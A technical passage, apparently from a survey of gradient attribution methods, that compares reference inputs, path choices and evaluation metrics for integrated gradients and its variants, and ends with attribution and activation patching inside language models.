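The classifier is equally uncertain at all three references, but the sign of each contribution depends on which one is used. The proposal therefore needs a rule for picking a point, such as choosing the one closest to the input. Haug and colleagues left this reference out of their experiments because it was available only for certain kinds of network and had no public implementation.

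A reference from another class helps explain why the model predicted one class rather than the other. But a random example of the other class differs from the input in many irrelevant ways. For example, a photograph of a dog on grass and one of a cat on a sofa differ in background as well as animal. GANMEX, a method from 2021, is designed to reduce these differences by using a generative network to produce a realistic example of the other class that is close to the input.

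*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to microscope slides of human tissue. A slide is so large that the software divides it into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers before classifying the whole slide. Vu and colleagues found the usual references unsuitable because a list of zeros may have an unintended meaning, the average favours the more common class, and random samples may come from the same class as the slide. For a slide with a tumour, they instead used patches from 30 slides without one.

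Contrastive integrated gradients also changes the quantity being explained. It divides up the squared distance between the logits at the input and those at the reference. This squared distance can't be negative, so its sign doesn't show whether the evidence favours the class or counts against it.

To grade the methods, Vu and colleagues started with patches from tumour-free slides and replaced them with patches from the tumour slide, in order of their attribution scores. The faster the classifier reached the right answer, the higher the grade. The table gives the results for two classifiers on slides from breast cancer patients.

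| Classifier | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Contrastive integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM, which weights patches by attention | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.950 |
| Simple three-layer network | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.965 |

Contrastive integrated gradients did clearly better on one classifier but barely better on the other. Both versions of integrated gradients used the same tumour-free patches as references, so this result isn't evidence for the choice of reference. Ordinary integrated gradients did no better than the plain gradient, which needs no reference, so a reference from the opposite class gave it no visible advantage in this test. Vu and colleagues argue that such a reference benefits ordinary integrated gradients too, but testing this would require running the method with several references.

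### Comparisons of references in 2020 and 2021

Two early studies did compare references with one another, using ablation tests.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports a test of reference inputs on 1,000 photographs that the classifier Inception V4 had labelled correctly. The test replaced the pixels with the highest attribution scores with either an average value or blurred pixels, and measured how quickly the logit of the correct class fell. Uniform noise and samples from the training data were better references than most of the others. When the test used blurred pixels as replacements, the blurred reference did as well as those two.

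A variant of the test removed a box of pixels around the centre of the heatmap, to avoid leaving neighbouring pixels that reveal what is missing. All the references then performed about the same, and only slightly better than a random heatmap. This is probably because photographers usually put the object in the middle, so even a random heatmap has its centre in about the right place.

A year later, Haug and colleagues ran a similar comparison on tabular data, where features have no natural neighbours. They tested four attribution methods, including DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, on five data sets covering subjects such as spam, credit card fraud and the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They replaced the highest-scored features with random noise and measured how far the classifier's F1 score fell.

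No reference was best everywhere. Constant values, blurred values, Gaussian noise and samples from the training data often did well. Uniform noise and the most distant example often failed to beat a random ordering of the features, although uniform noise had been among the best references for photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise produces implausible rows of data and that the most distant example may be an outlier. The constant and blurred references gave almost identical results, because blurring a row over randomly ordered neighbours pushes all its values towards a constant.

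These studies established that the choice of reference can greatly change the attributions. Their rankings of references are much less reliable, because the result of an ablation test also depends on the value that replaces the removed features.

### The replacement value decides the winner

In a linear model, replacing feature i with the value rᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient. This is exactly the score that feature i gets when the reference input is r. An attribution with reference r therefore gives the best possible ordering in a test that uses r as the replacement. If the bank's test replaces values with those of the average applicant, the years in the job matter most, and the average is the best reference. If it uses the values of the applicant who was just approved, debt matters most, and that applicant is the best reference. The test repeats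 the user's choice instead of checking it.

The early results fit this pattern. The blurred reference did well when the test blurred the pixels. Haug and colleagues standardised their continuous features, so if their noise was centred on zero, replacing a feature with noise was on average the same as replacing it with its mean. Such a test favours references near the mean, and constant values and training samples were among those that did well. Their networks weren't linear, so this can only be part of the explanation.

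Picard and colleagues showed that the replacement value changes which attribution method scores best, and they also examined whether a better test could avoid this problem. The insertion test reverses the usual one by starting with an image made entirely of replacement values and putting the highest-scored pixels back first. On ResNet-50, its ranking of methods changed much less between replacement values. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, so the test mostly measured how the network behaves on strange images. A combined score, which subtracts the usual test's result from the insertion score, also changed with the replacement value.

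They then compared the replacements on two properties. A good replacement should remove information, which they measured by the fall in the logits, without producing unnatural images. They measured unnaturalness by the distance between an image and the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the common replacements did well on both properties, and those that removed more information also produced stranger images. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted some class when the whole image consisted of replacement values. A picture that looks empty to a person may therefore contain evidence for the network, which is a reason to be cautious about using it as a reference input.

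Filling the gaps with realistic content from a generative model does not solve this. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the surrounding snow. The generative model would replace the removed snow with more snow, so the evidence would stay in the image. If the test removed the dog, the generative model might fill the gap with snow too, adding to the evidence.

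Picard and colleagues' own solution is to optimise an image for each network so that the layer before the last outputs nearly zero, leaving only the last layer's biases to contribute to the logits. This gives "absence of signal" a precise definition, based on the network's outputs rather than a person's judgement, and the images differ considerably between networks. The optimised image balanced the two properties better than the other replacements did. Part of that advantage comes from how the image is made, because the optimisation acts on the same internal outputs that determine the logits, and an image with outputs near zero can't be very far from the training images with the weakest outputs. They designed the image for grading attribution methods, and whether it is also a good reference for integrated gradients is a separate question.

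### What can be measured

The loan applicant must choose whether to ask about the average applicant or the one who was just approved, because no measurement can settle that choice. Once the applicant has chosen, we can test whether a reference fits the question. If a doctor asks why a slide looks cancerous rather than healthy, the network should classify the reference as healthy. If the question calls for a realistic comparison, the reference should resemble the training data or obey the relevant physical laws. The user can also list the features that have the same values in the input and the reference, since a zero attribution for those features doesn't show whether the network uses them.

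Computing the attributions with several references shows which conclusions depend on the choice of reference. In the loan example, debt lowers the score in all three comparisons, while the contributions of income and years in the job change sign. A bank could therefore say that debt counted against the applicant without specifying a comparison, but it would have to specify one for income. Using several references helps when a report has many readers with different questions. If a reader has one precise question, disagreement between the references is no reason to doubt the answer from the one that fits that question.

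In rare cases, researchers can check the scores against a known answer for the same reference. The equations of Lorenz-63 are known exactly, so Higgs and colleagues could apply the formula for integrated gradients both to the equations, which describe the physical system, and to the network trained to imitate it. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data, yet its attributions could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were best. A difference in reference can't explain this gap, because both calculations used the same one.

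## Flat stretches of the path and alternative paths

Saturation can still affect a path method that uses a well-chosen reference input, because most of the gradients the method averages can come from a long stretch of the path where the output is flat. How those gradients affect the scores depends on why the output is flat.

### A flat output with a steep gradient

The slope of the output along the straight line, dF/dα, is the sum over features of the partial derivative times the feature's difference from its reference value. In the clipped unit, this slope is zero beyond x = 1 because the only partial derivative is zero, so the flat stretch adds nothing to the score. With several features, the slope can also be zero because positive and negative terms cancel. The gradient is then perpendicular to the path and can be any size, just as a hillside can be steep even though a hiker following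 a contour line across it stays at the same height.

An example is F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 3(x₁ − x₂), with input (2, 2) and reference (0, 0). On the straight line from the reference to the input, both features equal 2α, so the second term is always 0. The output rises to 1 at α = 0.5 and stays there.

| Part of the path | Change in output | Gradient | Contribution to x₁ | Contribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
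| α from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | (4, −3) | 4 | −3 |
| α from 0.5 to 1 | 0 | (3, −3) | 3 | −3 |
| Whole path | 1 | | 7 | −6 |

The flat half contributes 3 and −3, which cancel in the total but not in the individual scores.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, describe saturation along a path in these terms and conclude that such a path doesn't move along the important features and that its scores are wrong. In this example, however, the scores are right. F is the sum of a term in x₁ and a term in x₂, so each score is the change in that feature's own term, whichever path we take. Setting x₁ to zero would lower the output by 7, and setting x₂ to zero would raise it by 6. In a trained network, large cancelling scores may come from real opposing effects like these or from erratic gradients, and checking completeness doesn't show which.

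### Cutting the path short

In 2020, Miglani and colleagues studied early flattening in three image classifiers, all now more than ten years old, and measured how much the flat stretch contributes to the scores. Their method, Split Integrated Gradients, finds the smallest α at which the logit has completed 90% of its total change and cuts the path there. Integrating separately over the two parts gives two sets of scores that add up to ordinary integrated gradients. They averaged the results over 2,500 ImageNet photographs, using 200 steps for each.

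The table gives the size of each of the two lists (the square root of the sum of its squared scores) and its cosine similarity to the full scores. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the list and the full scores have the same proportions.

| Network | Size of later scores relative to earlier ones | Similarity of earlier scores to full scores | Similarity of later scores to full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
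| Inception-v3 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

On Inception-v3, the part of the path after the cut produced only 10% of the change in the logit, but its scores were about 2.5 times as large as those from the part before the cut. Length explains much of this difference, since the cut came at α = 0.28 on average, leaving 72% of the path after it. On VGG-19, the two parts were almost equally long, so length can't explain the average ratio of 1.73, although a few photographs with extreme ratios could have inflated that average.

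Miglani and colleagues then ran an ablation test. They set pixels to zero in order of their scores, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two output curves. A useless ranking would give an area of 0. To measure instability, they made ten small random changes to each photograph and recorded the largest relative change in the scores.

| Network | Ablation area: before cut | After cut | Whole path | Instability: before cut | After cut | Whole path |
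|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 | 0.534 | 0.671 | 0.571 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 | 0.771 | 0.915 | 0.807 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 | 0.597 | 0.896 | 0.712 |

The truncated scores did best on both measures for all three networks. But the later scores contained some signal, because their ablation area was more than half that of the truncated scores.

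Truncated scores add up to only 90% of the change in output. Dividing them by 0.9 corrects the total but does not recover the full scores. In the example above, cutting the path at α = 0.45 leaves scores of 3.6 and −2.7. Rescaling turns these into 4 and −3, while the full scores are 7 and −6. The truncated scores are the exact integrated gradients of a different input, the point where the path was cut. For Inception-v3, that point is on average a photograph at 28% strength on a grey background. Truncation also breaks linearity, because the position of the cut depends on the function. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path, and comparing the truncated scores with the full ones if a long stretch is flat.

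### Weighting and spacing the steps

Instead of a sharp cut, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, weight each gradient by the slope of the output along the path:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ · dF/dα dα

They also concentrate the steps where the output rises:

1. Run the network at evenly spaced points and record the rise in each segment.
2. Distribute the steps over the segments in proportion to the rise.
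3. At each step, multiply the gradient by the slope and the step length, and add up the results.

In one example from Walker and colleagues, 31 of the 50 steps fell in the first fifth of the path. Changing the spacing of the steps doesn't change the exact integral, because shorter steps get less weight. It can reduce the numerical error, though, and because the algorithm rounds the number of steps in each segment, segments where the model's output barely rises get no steps and are left out of the sum. Walker and colleagues tested the two changes separately on ResNet-101. Their insertion test starts from a blurred image, and their deletion test is an ablation test that replaces pixels with black. Both average the class probability over the steps of the test.

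| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, even steps | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients, redistributed steps | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| Integrated decision gradients, even steps | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| Integrated decision gradients, redistributed steps | 0.586 | 0.110 |

Weighting helped more than spacing, and combining the two worked best. In a larger comparison on 5,000 photographs, the combination beat ordinary integrated gradients, the truncated method and two curved-path methods on all 12 pairings of test and network.

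Walker and colleagues claim that the method keeps completeness as long as the function never decreases. The clipped unit is a counterexample. As x goes from 0 to 2, the slope with respect to α is 2 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so the score is 2, but the output rises by only 1. In general, the scores add up to the integral of (dF/dα)² over the path. The proof changes the variable of integration from α to the output but omits the matching change in the path's speed. Including it would cancel the weight and give ordinary integrated gradients.

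Linearity fails too, since doubling the function quadruples the scores. The total is never negative, even when the output decreases from the reference to the input. The dummy property and implementation invariance still hold. The method may therefore be useful for ranking pixels, but its scores are no longer shares of the change in output.

Walker and colleagues defend the weights with a new axiom that requires a point on the path to contribute nothing if the output isn't changing there. In the two-feature example, it would discard the correct contributions of 3 and −3.

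### Taking a different route

Guided Integrated Gradients, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps both endpoints but bends the path. At each step it computes the gradient and moves only the features with the smallest partial derivatives, typically a tenth of them, towards their final values. Features with steep gradients move later, so the path avoids regions where the output is very sensitive.

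Guided Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and the dummy property, as any path method does, but not linearity, because its path depends on the network. In Walker and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-101, it raised the insertion score from 0.498 to 0.547 and lowered the deletion score from 0.181 to 0.155.

IG², Zhuo and Ge's method, changes the reference input as well as the route:

1. Pick an example of a different class.
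2. Starting from the input, change the features step by step so that the network's second-to-last layer responds more and more as it does to that example.
3. Use the last point reached as the reference input, and add up the gradients along the points visited.

Zhuo and Ge illustrate this with max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 0. The IG² path first lowers x₁ from 3 to 2, where the two terms are equal, and then lowers both features until it reaches (0, 1). If the features share the drop in output along the second part of the path equally, the scores are 2 and 1.

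The credit for x₂ comes from the choice of path, because a straight line from (0, 1) would still give 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Zhuo and Ge find a score of zero for x₂ counterintuitive, but the example has little to do with saturation, because the output rises steadily along the whole straight line. The disagreement is about how to share credit between two features when either alone could produce most of the output. The Shapley value with reference (0, 0) also gives 2 and 1.

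IG² is complete relative to the endpoint it finds, and it has the dummy property. Implementation invariance holds only if two networks agree at the second-to-last layer as well as at the output. On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.656 on insertion and 0.115 on deletion, compared with 0.476 and 0.205 for integrated gradients from a black image. But expected gradients, which follows straight lines from real examples, scored 0.557 on insertion and 0.116 on deletion. Most of the improvement on deletion may therefore come from a better reference, while the path seems to matter more for insertion.

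### Coarse structure before fine detail

A straight path from a black image adds outlines, texture and noise at the same rate. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds the large structures first. For each colour channel, it treats the difference between the photograph and the reference as a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a column of numbers, a row of numbers and a strength σ. In photographs, the strong patterns tend to contain the main shapes, and the weak ones the texture and noise.

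If σ₁ is the strength of the strongest pattern, a pattern of strength σ starts to appear at

α = 0.6 · (1 − σ/σ₁)

and reaches full strength 0.4 later. The strongest pattern is complete at α = 0.4, while one half as strong appears between 0.3 and 0.7. Users can change the overlap of 0.4, and an overlap of 1 gives the straight line.

Because the path depends only on the input and the reference, the method still satisfies completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy property, but not symmetry between individual pixels. One counterexample is an image of four pixels on a black background, where three pixels have the value 1 and the bottom right one is black.

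| Pixel | Value in the strongest pattern | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1.17 | 1 |
| Top right and bottom left | 0.72 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0.45 | 0 |

The top left and top right pixels reach the same final value by different routes, so they can get different scores even if the network treats them alike. The top left pixel also overshoots its final value, so the path isn't monotone, and a feature can get a negative score even if raising it never lowers the output. One benefit of the path is that the black pixel can get a nonzero score, because it leaves its reference value and returns. Kim and colleagues prove a different kind of symmetry, in which mirroring the input mirrors the scores if mirroring an image never changes the output.

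Their main metric, DiffID, subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. On 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-18, they tested three reference inputs.

| Method | Black image | Average colour | Blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

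With a black reference, the spectral path scored more than twice as high as the straight line, but its lead nearly vanished with a blurred reference. A blurred copy already contains the large shapes, so the spectral path has little coarse structure left to add first. Changing the reference while keeping the straight line can therefore provide much of the spectral path's benefit. Guided Integrated Gradients scored highest when the reference was the average colour. The spectral path was the least sensitive to the choice of reference, which helps users who have no reason to prefer one.

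Order alone doesn't explain the improvement either. A coarse-to-fine path that Kim and colleagues built from cosine waves averaged a DiffID of 0.273 over nine combinations of data set and network, about the same as the straight line's 0.288. The spectral path averaged 0.405. It took only about 16% longer to compute than integrated gradients, but it didn't transfer to text, where it performed nearly as well as integrated gradients mainly when the overlap made the path nearly straight.

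The choice of output also mattered. Explaining the logit instead of the softmax score lowered DiffID in all nine combinations, by 0.129 on average. This fits a remark by Miglani and colleagues that softmax can shrink gradients late in the path when predictions are confident, which has part of the same effect as truncation.

### A path through the predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the reference by the network's prediction instead of by an image. At the reference, every class has the same probability. Taking the square roots of the class probabilities places every prediction on a sphere of radius 1, and the path to the reference follows the shortest arc on that sphere. With two classes, if one starts with a probability of 0.9, its probability halfway along the path is about 0.72.

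The method then searches for inputs that produce these predictions. At each step it changes the photograph so that the prediction moves towards the next point on the arc, while limiting the change in both the prediction and the pixels. It also penalises rough, speckled changes. Finally, it adds up the gradients of the logit along the inputs it visited.

The smoothing is necessary because tiny changes that a person would hardly notice can make a network's prediction uncertain, as with adversarial examples. Without smoothing, the altered images looked speckled and the attributions scored worse in the tests. FRInGe therefore replaces the choice of a reference image with choices about smoothing and step limits.

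Completeness holds relative to the last input the path reaches, apart from numerical error. The network may still not be completely undecided at that input, and tighter limits on the pixel changes left it further from undecided. The dummy property still holds, but linearity does not, because the path depends on the network.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. FRInGe had the highest average on five of them by a metric that measures whether the scores of the inserted pixels rise in step with the network's confidence. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for integrated gradients and 0.577 for Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path runs from a blurred image to a sharp one. They had tuned FRInGe on other metrics, which makes this result more convincing. On the ordinary insertion test, Blur Integrated Gradients scored 0.563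 and FRInGe scored 0.492. They suggest that the blur path may have had an advantage because the test also blurred the images. Under small changes to the input, integrated gradients' scores were more stable than FRInGe's on four of the six networks.

### Inputs the network has never seen

A straight path from a black image to a photograph passes through dimmer versions of the photograph, while a straight path between two photographs passes through blends of the two, like double exposures. Training does little to make a network behave sensibly on these blends, but a path method still uses the network's gradients there.

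Some methods keep the path close to real images by moving through the internal space of a generative network. Kim and colleagues tested two of these methods on ImageNet with ResNet-18. The two methods scored 0.150 and 0.160 on DiffID, while the straight line scored 0.159, so the more realistic paths brought no visible benefit. The generative networks may have been too crude, and the scores for these methods depend on the generative network as well as the network being explained.

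*Local Path Integration for Attribution*, by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, instead takes the references from training images with logits similar to the input's. It groups the training images by their logits, into nine groups for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34, and picks representative images from the input's group. The method then averages gradients at random points on the straight lines from these images to the input. Like expected gradients, it is complete relative to an average over the references.

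Yang and colleagues want to satisfy weak dependence, Srinivas and Fleuret's requirement that scores depend only on the local linear function. They return to the function that equals 3x₁ + x₂ when both features exceed 1, and argue that a nearby reference gives scores in the ratio 3 to 1. This is true only if both features change by the same amount. For example, moving from a reference at (1.4, 1.1) to an input at (1.5, 1.5) gives scores of 0.3 and 0.4. A reference close enough to share the input's linear function could also lie on the same flat stretch, and saturation would return. With only seven or nine groups for 1,000 classes, the references are actually quite different photographs from the input, so the straight paths between them still pass through blends of the two images.

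On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, local path integration had the best insertion scores among the methods tested. On ResNet-34, it scored 0.547, compared with 0.526 for expected gradients and 0.489 for integrated gradients. The deletion results, where lower is better, were less consistent. On ResNet-34, the plain gradient scored 0.175, much better than local path integration at 0.257, and integrated gradients did worse than a random ordering.

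Critics of unrealistic paths usually support their alternatives with ablation tests, which use half-deleted photographs that are no more natural than dim ones. Retraining the network on altered images would bring them into its training distribution, but Yang and colleagues object that it would also change the network being explained. They designed DiffID so that the effects of unnatural images on insertion and deletion would partly cancel, but admit that it doesn't remove the problem. A method that uses gradients from unnatural images may even do well in these tests because both depend on how the network responds to such images.

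### Who chooses the metric

Most of these gains come from tests that the inventors of the winning method selected, and Yang and colleagues introduced DiffID in the same paper as their method. Comparisons by other groups are a useful check. Kim and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 include several rival paths:

| Path | ImageNet | Pet breeds | Flower species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
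| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.251 | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.382 | 0.019 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.263 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.521 | 0.253 |

IG² did best in most of Zhuo and Ge's own tests. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it scored only slightly better than the straight line on two data sets and much worse on the flower data set, though their random choice of target examples may have lowered its scores. Guided Integrated Gradients clearly improved on the straight line only on ImageNet. The spectral path had the best score in seven of the nine combinations of data set and network, but its inventors ran these tests, so the results need the same kind of outside check that IG² received.

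Kim and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scored point lies on the object. On average over three networks, it did in 67% of cases for the spectral path and 58% for integrated gradients. The test alters no pixels, so it avoids unnatural images, but it assumes that the network relies on the object and not its surroundings.

Synthetic data with known answers avoids that assumption but relies on another, a rule for sharing credit between features, which gives an advantage to methods that follow a similar rule. On one such benchmark, Zhuo and Ge measured agreement with the true Shapley values. A method designed to estimate Shapley values came first with 0.901, while IG² scored 0.833, integrated gradients 0.714 and Guided Integrated Gradients 0.681.

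## Saturation and reference prompts inside language models

A word can't be changed gradually the way a photograph can be dimmed, so attribution methods for text work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. The same methods can score a language model's internal parts, but the gradient again misses parts whose effect on the output has saturated.

### References and paths for words

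A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Integrated gradients scores every number in a token's embedding and sums these scores to get the token's score. The points between the reference embeddings and the actual ones do not correspond to tokens. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that a blend of two inputs exists only as embeddings.

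The simplest reference is the zero vector, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, suggest for text models as the counterpart of a black image. In many current models, this choice causes saturation almost immediately, because the model divides each vector by its typical size before a layer reads it. If that size is 1 for the full embedding, the first layer reads the embedding multiplied by

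α/√(α² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.00001, this factor is already 0.95 at α = 0.01, so a path with 50 evenly spaced points barely samples the rise. Later layers respond more gradually, because skip connections also pass on the undivided embedding. The problem is smaller in models that add a position vector to each embedding, provided that the path leaves that vector unchanged.

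Padding tokens, which extend short texts to a common length, may not be a neutral reference. Models normally ignore them, so training may never have given their embedding a meaning. A mask token is a better choice for models such as BERT, which are trained to predict the words it hides, but a text made up entirely of masks is still unlike their training data. Models that predict the next token usually have no mask token.

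Masking one word at a time keeps the rest of the sentence intact. By completeness, though, the word's score then equals the change in output from masking it, which takes only two runs of the model and no gradients to compute. The score therefore misses redundant evidence, such as "excellent" and "superb" in the same review.

A path can also go through real words whose embeddings lie roughly between the reference and the target, so that the gradients are computed at embeddings the model was trained on. However, the steps between words are long, and the gradient may change between one word and the next, so the scores may not add up to the change in output. Adding points between the words would reduce this error but reintroduce blended embeddings that match no real word.

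Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested changes to the gradient instead. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, they scored the input words of seven large language models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on tasks including fact checking and hate speech detection. They report that their modified gradient, GIM, outperformed existing gradient-based methods. They graded the methods by removing the highest-scored words or keeping only those, so the usual doubts about ablation tests apply.

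### Conductance of hidden units

As the input moves from x′ to x, the activation y of each hidden unit changes too. Dhamdhere and colleagues define the unit's conductance as

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · dy/dα dα

The conductance of a hidden unit is the part of the integrated gradients total that passes through that unit. In a layer that carries all the information from the input to the output, the conductances add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's outputs at the input x and the reference x′. As the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x, the layer's activations usually follow a curve, and conductance is the path method applied to that curve. Lundstrom and colleagues credit a later paper from 2018 with this observation and with a faster way to compute the scores.

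If a unit computes y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1), the gradient of the output with respect to y is zero at x = 1. With a reference of x = 0, however, the unit's conductance is 1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogleNet by removing filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. Across 100 photographs, the correlation with the resulting drop in the logit was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient. They argue that removing one filter at a time favours the gradient because the test resembles measuring a slope. In another test, they trained small classifiers on only the five highest-scored filters. Average accuracy was 68.9% with conductance and 56.9% with activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the gap was smaller, at 87.8% and 84.4% respectively.

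### Activation patching and its one-gradient approximation

Activation patching measures the effect of an internal part directly:

1. Run the model on a second prompt and store the part's activation.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace that activation with the stored one.
3. Measure the change in output, such as the probability of the right answer.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) call the second prompt the reference prompt. In one of their pairs, the original prompt names the city Barcelona and asks for the country, and the reference prompt does the same for Beijing. If patching a part of the model sharply lowers the probability of "Spain", that part mattered for the answer.

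Every part needs its own run. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where a and a′ are the activations on the original and reference prompts, L is the output measure, and the gradient is the one at the original prompt. Hanna and colleagues note that this is essentially gradient×input with a reference, so it has the same trouble with saturation.

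### A saturated attention head

An attention head copies information between tokens. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each token to give each token an attention score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors.

Suppose two tokens have values 1 and 0, so that the head's output is the weight w on the first token. On the original prompt, the attention scores are 8 and 0, and w is 0.9997. Replacing the first token's key with the one from the reference prompt changes its score to −8 and w to 0.0003. Activation patching on this key therefore gives a change of −0.9993 in the head's output.

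The slope of w with respect to the score is w(1 − w), which is 0.000335 at the original prompt. Attribution patching multiplies this by the score difference of −16 and gets −0.0054, about 186 times too small. The error affects the estimates for the head's keys and queries and whatever feeds into them. The estimate for the head's output is fine here because its gradient doesn't pass through this softmax.

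Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model Pythia-12B. Attribution patching ranked many keys and queries far too low, often where patching changed the attention weights substantially.

### Recomputing the softmax

The improved method, AtP*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, the weight changes by −0.9993 and the output's slope with respect to the weight is 1, so the estimate is exact. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes, but it doesn't help if the model saturates again in a later layer.

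AtP* also addresses cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true one. AtP* repeats the estimate with the gradient through a different layer set to zero each time, then averages the absolute values. When the zeroed layer is the one that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 1, the direct effect alone.

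Kramár and colleagues measured how much computation each method needed to find and confirm the parts with the largest effects. Recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention on the Barcelona prompt. Blocking layers recovered some important neurons, but helped less in averages over many prompts because cancellation tends to differ between prompts. The researchers judged only the rankings, so their results don't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

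Attention weights can also receive path-based scores. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, claim that integrated gradients can't be applied to attention maps alone, because the weights depend on the same features as the values they multiply. Conductance accounts for this dependence. If a weight and a value both rise steadily from 0 to 1, their product rises by 1 and each gets a conductance of 0.5, so the weights' scores alone don't add up to the whole change.

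### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna and colleagues applied the idea of integrated gradients to edges, the connections between a model's parts. They wanted to find circuits, small sets of edges that reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores an edge by multiplying the difference in the sending part's activation between the two prompts by the gradient at the receiving part. EAP-IG replaces this gradient with its average over blends of the two prompts' embeddings, usually at five points.

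If the attention score in the example moves evenly from −8 to 8 between the prompts, five points give an estimate of −0.947. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoint rule instead, but with only five steps this rule gives −1.051 in the example, which is no closer.

EAP-IG is not a true path integral for internal parts. Suppose a unit computes a = x² and the output is a², with x = 1 on the original prompt and x = 0 on the reference prompt. Patching the unit changes the output by −1. The gradient 2a averages 2/3 over x, so EAP-IG gives −2/3. Conductance accounts for the uneven change in a and gives the full magnitude of 1. A variant that blends activations instead of embeddings also gets the full effect, but the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

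Averaging also lets EAP-IG use the KL divergence as its output measure. The KL divergence measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. It is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the original prompt is zero for every edge. This makes it unusable for EAP, but the gradient is generally non-zero at the blends that EAP-IG averages over.

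On six tasks, Hanna and colleagues replaced the activations on all edges outside the circuit with those from the second prompt and measured how much of the original performance remained. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six. The gaps were largest in choosing verbs that agree with their subjects, where EAP's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges, and in naming a word's category. But on a task about who receives an object, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while activation patching soon passed 80%.

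It is less clear that EAP-IG did better because it corrected saturation. Its scores correlated better with activation patching than EAP's did, but its total error was not consistently lower, and its ranking was closer to activation patching's only for roughly the top 50 edges. Hanna and colleagues conclude that it gets the most important edges right, but they did not test separately whether those edges were the saturated ones.

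### Two tokens with the same information

Edin and colleagues describe a version of the redundant pair inside attention. Three tokens have attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values 1, 1 and 0. Lowering either of the first two scores moves the weight to the other token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. They prove that the gradient for attention score j is

sⱼ · the sum over k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

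where s are the weights and g are the output's gradients with respect to them. If all the tokens that receive appreciable weight have the same g, the gradient is close to zero.

Neither recomputing the softmax nor activation patching solves this, because both change one key at a time. A path between the prompts can solve it if both tokens change. When the third score stays at 0 and the first two move together from 8 to −8, the output falls by 0.999, and each of those two scores gets half of the change.

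GIM, Edin and colleagues' own method, flattens the attention weights during the backward pass so that tokens with other values also count. It also treats the scaling in normalisation layers as fixed, and it halves gradients at multiplications to correct the kind of doubling that gradient×input showed for x². Edin and colleagues chose the flattening by experiment, so it lacks the guarantee that completeness gives a path method.

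### Relevance patching

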